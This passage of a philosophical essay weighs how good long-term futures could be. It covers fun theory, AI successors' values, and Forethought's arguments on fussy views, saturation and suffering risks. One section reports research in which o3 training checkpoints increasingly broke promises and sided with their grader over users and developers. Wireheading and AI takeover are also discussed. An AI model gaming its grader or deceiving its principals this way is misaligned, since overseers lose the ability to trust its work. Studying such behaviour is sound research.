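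Yudkowsky thinks humans are different because evolution made exploration enjoyable instead of having us calculate when it would be useful. We now want novelty for its own sake, just as people enjoy sex even when they use contraception. Aliens who evolved differently might keep replaying the most exciting level of the best video game ever made for as long as their civilisation lasted, or need only a slight change of colours each time. Or they might get bored so much more easily than we do that, after seeing one day of one human's life, they would have no interest in the rest of us.

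### Don't all capable minds have to explore?

Critics reply that curiosity is too useful to be rare. Some discoveries prove valuable in ways nobody could have predicted, so a mind that investigated only what looked useful would miss them. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares, argues that a mind could make such discoveries without curiosity. Someone who sees an odd patch of dirt may dig it up out of curiosity and find treasure. A mind without curiosity could notice that odd things have sometimes turned out to be valuable, and make a policy of checking them whenever that took little effort. It could also adjust the policy much faster than evolution can adjust an emotion.

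The website describes a mind that controls a billion galaxies and wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up one galaxy over a million years trying every plausible recipe. Then it would turn the rest into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that forever. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

This shows that a capable mind needn't enjoy novelty, but it doesn't show that few capable minds will. Humans came to value exploration for itself because it had been useful to their ancestors, and *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that the same might happen to AIs built from language models. It adds that an AI with a curiosity drive might well replace the drive with a more efficient calculation. But that seems to conflict with its argument that an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse a pill that made it want happiness, because it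 would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse a pill that made it value discovery only for its usefulness. So a great deal depends on what an AI values when it first becomes able to change itself.

Another critic, in an online discussion, argued that useful exploration would be valuable in itself. Any ambitious agent would have to do mathematics, develop new technology, study history and hold accurate beliefs about all of them. The critic predicted that a paperclip maker's career could fill better books than any humans have written, though its future would still be much less valuable than one aimed at human values. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't sure anyone would be there to see it, and was confident that nobody would be there to enjoy it. If he is right, the paperclip maker's future fails because nobody enjoys it, whether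 or not it is boring.

If the cheesecake eater were conscious and enjoyed its search, its future could score close to zero without being bleak. A million years of inventive cooking across one galaxy might contain more novelty than all of human history but would use only a billionth of the available galaxies.

People also differ in how much novelty they want. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* asked whether Yudkowsky had described the human idea of boredom or only his own, since many people are happy to keep succeeding in the same way for years. Another contrasted players who enjoy thousands of rounds of *Mario Kart* with those who need each new *Final Fantasy*. A third thought that even the contented people's lives changed more than it seemed, and that they would find a truly static life unbearable. If some people really would be happy with little novelty, a mind with their tastes would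 have inherited human values but might still build a future that Yudkowsky considered nearly worthless.

### How small a difference would be fatal?

Each of Yudkowsky's three minds lacks something large. Carlsmith describes a broader lesson that people often take from Yudkowsky's work, which is that a future optimised as hard as possible for one agent's values tends to be worth little to another agent whose values are slightly different. Carlsmith notes Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular kinds of slight difference. Removing boredom altogether is a much bigger change than wanting a little less novelty.

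The best formal argument Carlsmith has seen for the broader claim is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people aim at it. Two sets of values can agree about almost every option people ordinarily have. But a mind that can rearrange galaxies has far more options, many so strange that the two sets disagree about them. The option it likes best might be no better by our standards than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth nothing to us.

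However, this argument also applies to differences among humans. Ordinary and negative utilitarians have the same kind of body and brain, and often read the same blogs. Yet with complete control of the universe, ordinary utilitarians would aim for bliss and negative utilitarians for nothingness. Even two hedonists with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure might each find the other's hedonium worthless. Carlsmith has friends who endorse repeated bliss or experience machines. If they still did so after careful reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard them as little better than paperclip makers.

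Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If so, something must stop small differences between human values from being fatal. Otherwise, nobody could trust anyone with the future, including themselves after reading a book that slightly changed their values, and Carlsmith rejects that conclusion. People's values might converge if they thought for long enough, though Carlsmith says nobody has shown this. Or modest resources might satisfy people's selfish and local desires, leaving their more impartial values to determine how the rest is used.

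Whatever protects humans from each other might also work for some AIs. An AI's values will probably start further from ours than another human's do, but the argument from Goodhart's law doesn't establish how far is too far. How the AI's values combine also matters. An AI that mostly wanted paperclips but cared a little about what others wanted might leave us a galaxy. As with the compromise between hedonists and fun theorists, that would be a very good outcome only if one flourishing galaxy is nearly as good as a billion.

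Carlsmith argues that much of the danger depends on assuming that one agent has complete control. Human societies don't depend on everyone having the same values, because laws, incentives and rival powers prevent any one person from deciding everything. But dividing power among many minds isn't enough, because someone who wants a good future has to hold enough of the power to protect it. If one AI aims to make paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, the universe may end up filled with all three.

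### Putting odds on AI successors

In an online essay from November 2025, the writer tries to estimate how likely AIs that replaced humanity would be to create a future we would recognise as valuable. The essayist quotes Yudkowsky's statement in an interview that a good future contains "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun", then divides this standard into separate traits, partly using a list from *Value is Fragile*, and gives each a probability.

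| Trait | Estimate | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious | 0.8 | Language models can answer questions about their own intentions and seem to think that being them feels like something |
| More than one mind | 0.9 | Distances between stars would force separate minds to form |
| Care about each other | 0.99, if they want to have fun | Having fun together requires treating other players well |
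| Get bored | 0.9 | Working AIs need some way to avoid getting stuck in loops |
| Avoid wireheading | 0.8 | Developers must solve this problem before they can build capable general agents |
| Keep learning actively | 0.9 | Successful AI agents already choose what to learn next |

Wireheading means seizing control of one's own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was for. The essayist also gives AIs a 50% chance of feeling that they have free will, but leaves this out because a future could be valuable without it. Multiplying the other six gives

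0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.46

The essayist lowers this to about a third, because the list doesn't include everything that matters.

The essayist admits that the individual probabilities are guesses. Multiplying them also treats the traits as independent, since the essay doesn't say that any estimate except the one for caring is conditional on the other traits. Without that assumption, the same estimates allow the chance of getting every trait to be anywhere from about 0.3, if different AIs lack different traits, to about 0.8, if the same AIs lack nearly all of them.

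The essay gives a reason to expect some traits to go together. The essayist thinks an AI that relies heavily on searching through possible plans is less likely to be conscious, and that a powerful planner is more likely to find a way to tamper with its own reward. If exactly the same AIs failed both tests, we should count that 20% risk only once, and the product would rise to 0.58. Training on human writing might link other traits too.

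The essayist also multiplies the chances of *lacking* each trait, to estimate how likely a future is that keeps nothing of value:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0000004

That puts the chance that every trait is missing at four in ten million, and the essayist concludes that the classic paperclip scenario is negligible. But as a commenter pointed out, Yudkowsky thinks that losing any one essential trait leaves almost nothing of value. If all six are essential, the chance of a nearly worthless future is 1 − 0.46, or 54%. The same six guesses can therefore support near-certainty that something of value survives, if the traits add value separately, or slightly worse than even odds of a good future, if they are worth little without each other.

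Even an AI with all six traits might not create a valuable future. Another commenter imagined self-aware paperclip makers who cooperate, keep learning, avoid loops and insist on real paperclips. They would pass most of the tests and still fill the universe with paperclips. The estimate for boredom has a similar weakness, because a device that stops a program from repeating the same word isn't a desire for new experiences over millions of years. The essayist accepts that some kinds of boredom wouldn't be valuable. AIs might also lose a trait later. A third commenter suggested that a conscious AI that didn't value consciousness would eventually get rid of it.

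The most serious omission is enjoyment. Yudkowsky's list includes beings with enjoyable experiences, but the essay divides fun into boredom, avoiding wireheading, learning and a sense of free will. A mind could be conscious, curious, easily bored and in touch with reality, and still be miserable. A hedonist would care more about whether the AIs are happy than about anything else in the table. The 80% chance of consciousness would mostly worry a minimalist, since only conscious beings can suffer.

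### Would an AI want the reward or the real thing?

Newer evidence is relevant to the estimate for wireheading. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that pursues the task itself and one that pursues a high score behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

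Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's leadership valued honesty while the grader rewarded finishing the task, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. If what the grader rewarded had no influence on the model, the first copy should have broken the promise no more often than the second.

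Højmark and colleagues ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. None of these versions had received safety training, so we can't infer from these results how the released o3 would behave.

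Trying to please a grader is also different from wireheading. The model in the promise test still wrote working code, and it may have wanted approval only as a means to something else, which the researchers deliberately allow for in their definition. Only a model that wanted the reward for its own sake would resemble the mind Yudkowsky describes, which is satisfied with the feeling of discovery.

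But the results do weaken the essayist's main reason for optimism, that developers would have to solve this problem before they could build capable agents. In the o3 run, training to make the model more capable also made it more inclined to side with the grader. More such training may not fix this, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward can score as well as one that shares its developers' goals. This seems a good reason to put the chance of avoiding wireheading below 80%, though how far below is unclear. At 50%, the essayist's product would fall from 0.46 to 0.29.

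A hedonist would have no reason to make that correction. If an AI felt pleasure whenever its reward signal was high, and seized control of the signal to keep it high forever, a fun theorist would see a mind cut off from everything worth doing, but a hedonist might consider this future better than one full of curious, sociable AIs who were only moderately happy.

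## How narrow is the range of near-best futures?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, the Forethought researchers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that a future could lose most of its value through faults much smaller than those of Yudkowsky's three minds.

Their test case is common-sense utopia, the happy solar system that scored 0.8 on one axiology and 0.0001 on another. Its people are free and happy and have many cultures to choose from, science advances safely, and even wild animals hardly suffer. Someone who thinks people should get to live the lives they want will give this world a high score. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's forum name) admit that their intuitions strongly favour it. They would rather have common-sense utopia for certain than a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction, though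 they think these intuitions are mistaken.

Their claim is about fussy and easygoing views. A view is fussy if it implies that very few of the futures in which humanity survives, say under 1%, would be mostly great, assuming people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever it is.

### How a happy world could fall short

The present day gives some reason to worry because, as Forethought points out, people with very different moral views all see a catastrophe in progress. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans see children dying of preventable diseases and borders that keep people poor, and socialists see extreme inequality and alienated workers. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year, which may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. In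 earlier societies, slavery and the subjugation of women came from people's beliefs, not from a shortage of resources, and even the victims often didn't see these practices as wrong.

These groups can't all be right, since some want what others consider a catastrophe. But if any of them is right, a rich society can go badly wrong without most of its members noticing.

The people of common-sense utopia could make such a mistake about wellbeing. As with the happiness machines, the best future according to hedonism could lose almost all its value according to an objective list theory, and vice versa, so no policy is safe under both.

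They could also be wrong about how many people there should be. Totalists would want a far larger population. On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some positive level. Suppose that level is 5, and a trillion digital minds each run for one happy hour, with a lifetime wellbeing of 3. Totalists count this as a gain of 3 trillion, but on the critical-level view it is a loss of 2 trillion.

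If people can own digital minds like other software, those minds may be much worse off than they could be. Even if they enjoy their work, owning them might be wrong, or switching one off might kill it. But if digital minds get full voting rights and multiply quickly, they will soon outvote everyone else. Someone who thinks human values have special importance might see that as the loss of nearly everything worthwhile.

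A civilisation could also care too little about later generations. Suppose people count each year's wellbeing as 2% less important than the previous year's. They would accept a benefit next year even if it caused an equally large loss every year for a million years, starting 250 years from now, because they would count all those losses together as only about a third of the benefit.

Forethought lists many other possible mistakes. A society might ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban recreational drugs, or allow too much suffering for the sake of autonomy. It might give distant galaxies to whoever reaches them first, or fix its values permanently before thinking them through.

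Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that we overrate utopias that seem just within reach. People often believe that one more improvement would make their lives nearly perfect, then get it and find they want something else. We might adapt to common-sense utopia in the same way and realise how much better things could be. But people who adapt to good fortune can stop appreciating it, so the later judgement isn't necessarily more accurate.

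### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one fault could remove most of a future's value because that value may be a *product* of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. A world of happy, free clones would then do badly because it scores so low on variety. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is only 0.02.

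In their simple model, there are five factors. Each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the others are:

*v* = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × *f*₃ × *f*₄ × *f*₅

Each factor averages 1/2, so the expected value of the future is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. The distribution is very uneven.

| Future | Value |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.009 |
| Mean | 0.031 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 |
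| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 |

A future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future in this example, though they define it elsewhere as the 99.99th. If we use the 99.99th percentile instead and divide by 0.64, the first future's value is about 0.05, and only about 0.6% of futures are mostly great.

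This result comes almost entirely from multiplying the five factors. If value were their *average* instead, about 62% of futures would be mostly great. So the model shows what follows if every factor is essential, as Yudkowsky thinks some values are, but it gives no evidence that they are. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the analogy of someone whose life is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression. A problem like that can ruin much of a life, but many people with chronic pain still have lives well worth living, which suggests that the other parts of their lives keep some value of their own.

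The assumption that the factors are independent is also doubtful. A civilisation wise enough to get population ethics right would probably do better than average on digital minds too. In the extreme case where all five factors are always equal, the expected value rises from 1/32 to 1/6, and 13% of futures are mostly great. Moorhouse similarly points out, in the comments on MacAskill and finm's summary, that a stronger correlation between the factors can greatly improve the expected future without improving the average of any single factor.

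In the same comments, Carl Shulman argues that a very fragile future is hard to improve substantially, because if its value depends on a great many factors, the others can still ruin it after one is fixed. Going from a ten-billionth of the best possible value to a billionth is a tenfold improvement, but almost all of the value is still missing. MacAskill replies that this is true with a hundred factors but perhaps not with five, especially if a society has already got the other four right.

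A product of numbers between 0 and 1 can never be negative, so the model leaves out every future that is worse than extinction. Letting the factors go below zero wouldn't fix this, because two negative factors would multiply to a positive one, and a world both cruel and unfree could come out as good. The model would have to subtract suffering as a separate term. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) focuses on making good futures better, and accepts that preventing suffering on an enormous scale might be the top priority on some values. That scope is reasonable, but it means that 1/32 is not an estimate of how good the future will be. If there were also a 5% chance of a future worth −1, the expected value would be about −0.02.

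### Why linear views are fussy

The other argument in *No Easy Eutopia* doesn't depend on multiplying factors. It asks how the greatest achievable value grows as a civilisation gets more resources. On a linear view, such as totalism, twice the resources can produce twice the value. If *s* is the share of the available resources that a civilisation uses, and *e* is how much value it gets from each unit compared with the best possible use, then a future without bads scores

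*v* = *s* × *e*

For a mostly-great future, both numbers have to be above 0.5. A civilisation that used 80% of the resources but got only 40% of the possible value from each unit would score 0.32.

A small civilisation fails because *s* is tiny. Forethought estimates that humanity could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would score about one 20-billionth.

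A large civilisation could still fail because *e* is low. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses of resources to be far better than nearly all the others. Many things already follow this pattern, including wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers. Experiences seem to follow it too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Gómez-Emilsson's survey suggests that people's best experiences are far more intense than the rest. Other kinds of mind might be capable of far more intense experiences than ours.

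The evidence about experiences is weaker than the evidence about scale. Russell was probably exaggerating, as Moorhouse and MacAskill say. An intense experience may also need more resources than a mild one, which would reduce its advantage in *e*, the value per unit of resources. Most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that is hardly relevant if people would never choose them. We need to compare the best use of resources with the uses people would probably choose, such as supporting happy lives.

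Moorhouse and MacAskill think uncertainty about this is enough for their argument. Suppose the best use of a star is equally likely to be twice as good as supporting ordinary happy lives, or a thousand times as good. On average it is 501 times as good, so ordinary lives look nearly worthless by comparison. But if we instead work out the value of ordinary lives as a fraction of the best use, we get 0.5 in one case and 0.001 in the other, which average about 0.25. The first calculation keeps the value of ordinary lives fixed, while the second keeps the value of the best use fixed. We need a reason to prefer one of them before we can tell how much the uncertainty matters.

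A totalist might have other uses for a galaxy, such as trying to create infinite value or attempting acausal trade, in which civilisations that can't communicate cooperate by predicting what each other would do. A civilisation would try the most promising options first, so additional resources might add less and less value. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that using resources this way would still be a very specific aim, which a civilisation is unlikely to achieve by accident.

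### When value levels off

Linear views can rank a tiny chance of a near-best future above guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this absurd, which is a reason to think that value is bounded, meaning that it can approach a maximum but never exceed it. One simple bounded rule is

*v*(*x*) = 1 − 2^(−*x*), for *x* ≥ 0

Let one unit of *x* be the good in common-sense utopia, which fills one star system. One system is worth 0.5, two are worth 0.75, and ten are worth about 0.999, because each additional system adds half of the remaining distance to the maximum of 1. Common-sense utopia is therefore on the edge of being mostly great, and a civilisation with a few stars could be near-best.

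But *x* could measure the good in the whole universe or only the good that humanity adds. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if it measures the whole universe, the bounded view becomes linear in practice. The universe is probably vast and may contain many other civilisations, so humanity's contribution would cover such a small part of the curve that this part would look straight.

This is true of many curves, such as *x*/(1 + *x*), but not all. With 1 − 2^(−*x*), each new system closes half of the remaining gap, however much good already exists. If aliens already have a hundred flourishing systems, humanity's first adds a tiny amount of value, but that is still half of everything humanity could add, so common-sense utopia would still score 0.5. So a bound on the value of the whole universe doesn't always make a view fussy.

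If *x* measures only what humanity adds, it leads to strange conclusions about some choices. Suppose aliens have either no flourishing star systems or one, with equal probability. Plan A adds two systems in either case. Plan B adds 3.1 if the aliens have none and 1.1 if they have one.

| | Aliens have none | Aliens have one | Average of *v*(what humanity adds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total under plan A | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
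| Total under plan B | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.71 |

Under plan A, the universe has a 50% chance of ending up with 2 flourishing systems and a 50% chance of ending up with 3. Under plan B, it ends up with 2.1 or 3.1, with the same chances. Plan B seems clearly better for the universe, yet plan A has the higher score. Philosophers call this a violation of stochastic dominance.

### Counting goods and bads together or apart

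Even someone who accepts this result has to decide how to include suffering. We can extend the rule to bads by mirroring it, so that *v*(−*x*) = −*v*(*x*). With *g* units of goods and *b* units of bads, there are two ways to value a future:

- Separately: *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*b*)
- Jointly: *v*(*g* − *b*)

The two can be close on small scales but very different on large ones. Humanity could reach about 10²² stars.

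| Goods (star systems) | Bads (star systems) | Separately | Jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²² | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10²² | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10²² | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10²² | 10²² | 0 | 0 |
| 10²² + 1 | 10²² | 0 | 0.5 |

The fourth row describes a civilisation in which nearly every star system is as good as common-sense utopia and two are as bad as that utopia is good. If we count goods and bads separately, the goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the bads −0.75, so the total is 0.25. That is worse than a single utopian star system in an otherwise empty universe. Doubling the goods would add almost nothing, whereas fixing one of the bad systems would double the total.

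So people who think happiness is good in itself can end up devoting nearly all their efforts to removing the last remaining bads, because once a civilisation has plenty of goods, adding more hardly matters. To be mostly great, this civilisation must keep its bads below one part in 10²². The same share of the world's current wealth of about $400 trillion would be a few millionths of a cent.

Bads could also be worse than this mirrored rule allows. Forethought finds it hard to believe that bads have any meaningful limit, because a terrible world could always get much worse by getting bigger. Under the mirrored rule, if a future contained fifty star systems of misery and nothing good, multiplying the misery by a billion would make that future worse by less than 10⁻¹⁵. Adding one happy person, a hundred-billionth of a system's worth of good, would more than make up for that. If we instead subtract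 bads without limit, a single bad system cancels out everything good in the other 10²².

Counting jointly avoids giving too much weight to small amounts of suffering, and it is the only kind of bounded view that Moorhouse and MacAskill accept as easygoing. Its main drawback, shown in the last two rows of the table, is that tiny changes can greatly alter a future's score. A universe half full of misery scores 0 when goods and bads balance exactly, but adding one happy star system raises the score to 0.5, and adding a few more makes the future near-best. If there is no limit to how much bads can lower the score, the view may also favour human extinction, since a tiny chance of a universe full of misery could outweigh a large chance of a near-best future.

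In a comment on the summary, a reader, OscarD, proposed multiplying people's *average* wellbeing by a bounded function of how many people there are. One more happy star system would hardly change the average across the universe, so the score would stay close to 0. MacAskill agreed that this solves the problem and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed something similar. He added that the view would be linear in practice unless it measured only humanity's contribution, and that it would probably make near-term extinction look good.

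Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are few and not very plausible. Their argument is weaker than the table of results suggests, because nearly every theory in this area has implications people find absurd. They reject joint counting because it lets one star tip the balance. But separate counting, which they find more natural, makes a future a disaster if just two of its 10²² star systems are bad. Someone who finds the second result harder to accept than the first has a good reason to keep an easygoing view.

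### Where suffering-focused views fit

People who give suffering extra weight but add everything up have linear views. On these views, a mostly great future can contain some bads, but the civilisation must use most of its resources very well. If a civilisation uses every star as well as possible except for a fraction *f* that produces equally strong bads, its score is (1 − *f*) − *kf*, where *k* is again the weight given to bads. The future is then mostly great if *f* is below 25% when *k* = 1, or below about 2.4% when *k* = 20.

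Bounded views can be far stricter. Suppose that bads have no limit but the goods can never be worth more than *c*:

*V* = *c*(1 − 2^(−*g*)) − *b*

With *c* = 1, one star system of misery cancels everything good that the universe could contain. With *c* = 0.01, a hundredth of a system is enough, and with *c* = 10⁻¹¹, one miserable life is enough. As *c* approaches 0, the formula approaches −*b*, which is strict negative utilitarianism. So views can vary continuously from valuing a flourishing galaxy to thinking only suffering counts.

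When *c* reaches 0, the scale usually breaks down. If the absence of bads is the only good, and extinction leaves no bads behind, then no feasible future is better than extinction, so 0 and 1 would have to stand for the same value. Strict minimalists are therefore neither fussy nor easygoing in Forethought's sense.

Even a strict minimalist would think that survival could be better than extinction if humans would reduce suffering that would otherwise continue, such as that of wild animals. The scale would then work again. Suppose wild animals would suffer 100 units in total after human extinction, and the best feasible civilisation would reduce this to 20, including any suffering of its own. A future with 40 units of suffering would score (100 − 40) / 80 = 0.75, while one that spread wild animals to other planets and produced 180 units would score −1. This minimalist could even be easygoing,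 if most surviving civilisations would bring the total below 60 and so score above 0.5.

### If variety matters across the whole universe

If a newer theory is right, good futures could be even harder to reach. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which MacAskill developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, starts from the idea that a universe of varied, excellent lives is better than one filled with copies of the best life. On this view, the first copies of an experience have almost full value, but another adds very little once a great many similar experiences exist.

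MacAskill compares the possible kinds of experience to a colour wheel with a small light behind each point. Creating an experience brightens its own point and those nearby, each up to a fixed maximum. The best future lights up as much of the wheel as possible. A simplified version has only nine kinds of experience, each contributing at most 1. Because similar kinds light up each other's areas, endless copies of one life could get close to 6 out of 9. The full theory would have trillions of trillions of kinds, each lighting up only a tiny area, so repeated bliss would be worth almost nothing compared with the best future.

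In reply to comments on the draft of *The Saturation View*, MacAskill concludes that eutopia would be a very narrow target. Katja Grace had objected to Yudkowsky that it doesn't seem hard to describe a future much better than one experience replayed forever. MacAskill answers that such a future could still fall far short of eutopia. Lives that were all joyful and all different, but still recognisably human, might cover only a small part of the wheel.

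The Saturation View goes well beyond fun theory. Yudkowsky wants each person to keep meeting things that are new *to them*. A child's first Rubik's Cube counts, even if trillions of children have already solved one. On the Saturation View, that child's experience would add little value to the universe unless it differed from the others' in some important way. A fun theorist could therefore reject repeated bliss without accepting that a human future misses most of what matters.

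Critics object that nobody benefits from the extra variety. *The Reified Referent* argues that a change can't make the world better if no individual gains from it. It adds that valuing variety may be dangerous from a suffering-focused point of view, because it could favour a wider range of feelings over stability and calm. MacAskill compares the universe to a single life. Most people would choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetitions of the best one, even if they could never get bored, and he thinks we should judge a universe the same way. However, a person who chooses a varied life experiences all of that variety, while no one would experience all the variety in a universe.

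The Saturation View also counts goods and bads separately, so it faces the same choice about suffering. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that if the badness of suffering levels off, a billion tortured lives could count the same as a trillion, but if it doesn't, tiny chances of immense suffering dominate every decision. MacAskill considers this dilemma the strongest argument against his view. He also notes that if bads level off at a more extreme value than goods do, enough varied suffering could outweigh any amount of good.

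### Averaging fussy and easygoing views

Someone who can't decide between these views might average them. Forethought imagines a person who gives equal credence to one linear view and two bounded ones. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each bounded view, for an average of 0.53, which is just enough to count as mostly great.

But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this can't be right. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, the best feasible future became over a billion times better. If we still score that future as 1, the score of anything on the scale of our solar system falls to less than a billionth of what it was. Someone choosing between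 two policies for Earth would then have to almost ignore their linear view, just because the universe turned out to be bigger.

Suppose instead that common-sense utopia is equally good on all three views, with a value of 1. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the linear view and 1.25 on each bounded view, for an average of about 3,334. Common-sense utopia now scores 0.0003 instead of 0.53. The person has gone from easygoing to extremely fussy with no change in their three views or their credences.

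Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the more plausible methods of comparison give linear views more influence, though they don't draw a strong conclusion. One method uses a range of views that ends in negative utilitarianism. Ordinary and negative utilitarians seem to agree about how bad suffering is, so we can use suffering as a common unit to compare how much each view values the goods. But they also note that someone with a linear view should care most about what happens if the universe allows far more value than it seems to, and so might let other views decide what to do if it doesn't.

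### What a low score means

Even if common-sense utopia scores 0.0003, the people living in it are no worse off. It would have over ten times today's population, all of them wonderfully happy. On a linear view, most of the shortfall is good lives that never begin, in galaxies that nobody reaches. Anyone who thinks it is no loss when a happy person never comes into existence can accept the arithmetic without regretting the result.

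The score also depends on where we put the top of the scale. OscarD asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures, which lie above the point that Moorhouse and MacAskill call 1. In the five-factor model, this choice makes little difference, because the highest possible value is 1 and the 99.99th percentile is already 0.64. But if a few uses of resources are thousands of times better than the rest, the very best futures might score in the thousands, and a future called near-best would have only a tiny fraction of the value that was possible.

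Cosmos Institute objects to ranking futures with a formula. It holds that people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results. Citing Popper, it adds that if human knowledge grows, a theorist today can't anticipate what people will only discover later. MacAskill agrees with much of this. He thinks we should act as if we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. But our ignorance doesn't make the range of near-best futures wider. If people have to discover what is valuable through long experience and argument, a civilisation that stopped looking would probably miss most of it.

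## What each view says about survival, catastrophe and improvement

Only a civilisation that survives can keep looking for what is valuable, but it might stop looking, or spread misery across the galaxy. People who want the long-term future to go well can try to make human survival more likely, prevent futures with vast suffering, or improve the futures in which humanity survives. They have limited money and effort to divide among the three, and how they should divide them depends heavily on what they think makes a future good.

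### Survival or improvement

MacAskill compares survival with improvement by expressing the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*. *S* is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a near-total loss of value, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. *F* is the expected value of the future if it does, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1.

Suppose *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1, which is close to what MacAskill believes. The future is then worth 0.08 in expectation. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 0.1 to just 0.125 would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

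Improvement can add more value than guaranteeing survival whenever *F* is lower than *S*, so the comparison depends heavily on whether one's view is fussy or easygoing. On an easygoing view, *F* might be 0.9. Guaranteeing survival would then add 0.18, while perfecting the surviving futures would add only 0.08.

These figures are for complete solutions, which nobody has. MacAskill thinks progress on improvement is probably harder, so he claims only that the two aims have roughly similar priority. On the other hand, a world that narrowly escapes extinction is probably badly run, and its future may be worse than average. If such worlds have an *F* of 0.05, guaranteeing survival adds 0.01 instead of 0.02.

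Hedonists and fun theorists could both accept this arithmetic and still work against each other, because they disagree about whether hedonium would be an improvement. Yudkowsky mainly fears that minds without human values will take over. Under MacAskill's definition, such a takeover mostly counts as a threat to survival, even if those minds flourish by their own standards.

If surviving futures contain so much suffering that they are worse than extinction on average, *F* is below zero, and making survival more likely makes things worse.

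### Why suffering-focused views put s-risks first

Gloor explains in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* why someone can hope for paradise and still not work towards it. In a hypothetical case, there is a 10% chance that life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is now, with its poverty, disease and factory farms. There is another 10% chance that civilisation spreads through space and creates astronomical numbers of suffering beings, with hardly any happiness. The second possibility is an s-risk, a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far.

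Suppose a future in which life on Earth continues as it is now has a 10% probability and contains one unit of suffering, while a future of astronomical suffering contains a billion units. A project that turned every future of the first kind into a paradise without suffering would prevent 0.1 units in expectation. A project that cut the probability of astronomical suffering by one percentage point would prevent 10 million.

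A mostly happy future can also carry an s-risk. Gloor describes a "flawed paradise" that fills the galaxies with happy lives but leaves 1% of its inhabitants in constant misery. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would rank it close to the best possible future. On a weakly suffering-focused view, it would be about as good as life on Earth continuing unchanged, and on a strictly suffering-focused view it would be far worse than that.

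Gloor suggests that a view clearly puts s-risks first if it makes preventing extreme suffering 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the best happiness. At lower weights, the priority depends on which futures are likely. Gloor guesses, without data, that near-paradises are about 40 times less likely than spacefaring futures with much less happiness, though most of those would still contain some.

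MacAskill gives suffering a weight of between four and ten. He expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad things, and notes that many s-risk researchers have concluded that they don't know how to reduce these risks. He therefore leans towards pursuing the benefits of a good future, but is far from certain.

Fun theorists may have more reason to worry about suffering than they realise. If a good life needs many things at once but pain is bad by itself, a mediocre future could easily be worse than nothing. For example, a future that lacks variety or freedom might achieve only 0.03 of the possible good and contain suffering worth −0.05. Its total would be −0.02, even if happiness and suffering have equal weight. Gloor points out that people who consider good futures fragile and bad ones easy to produce may end up with much the same priorities as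 people who give suffering extra weight.

### Is it good to reduce the risk of extinction?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, ask whether human survival would be good on balance. They first model a future in which today's humans and animals spread through space. Extrapolating from the present in this way settles very little, because the result is positive if each being's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight.

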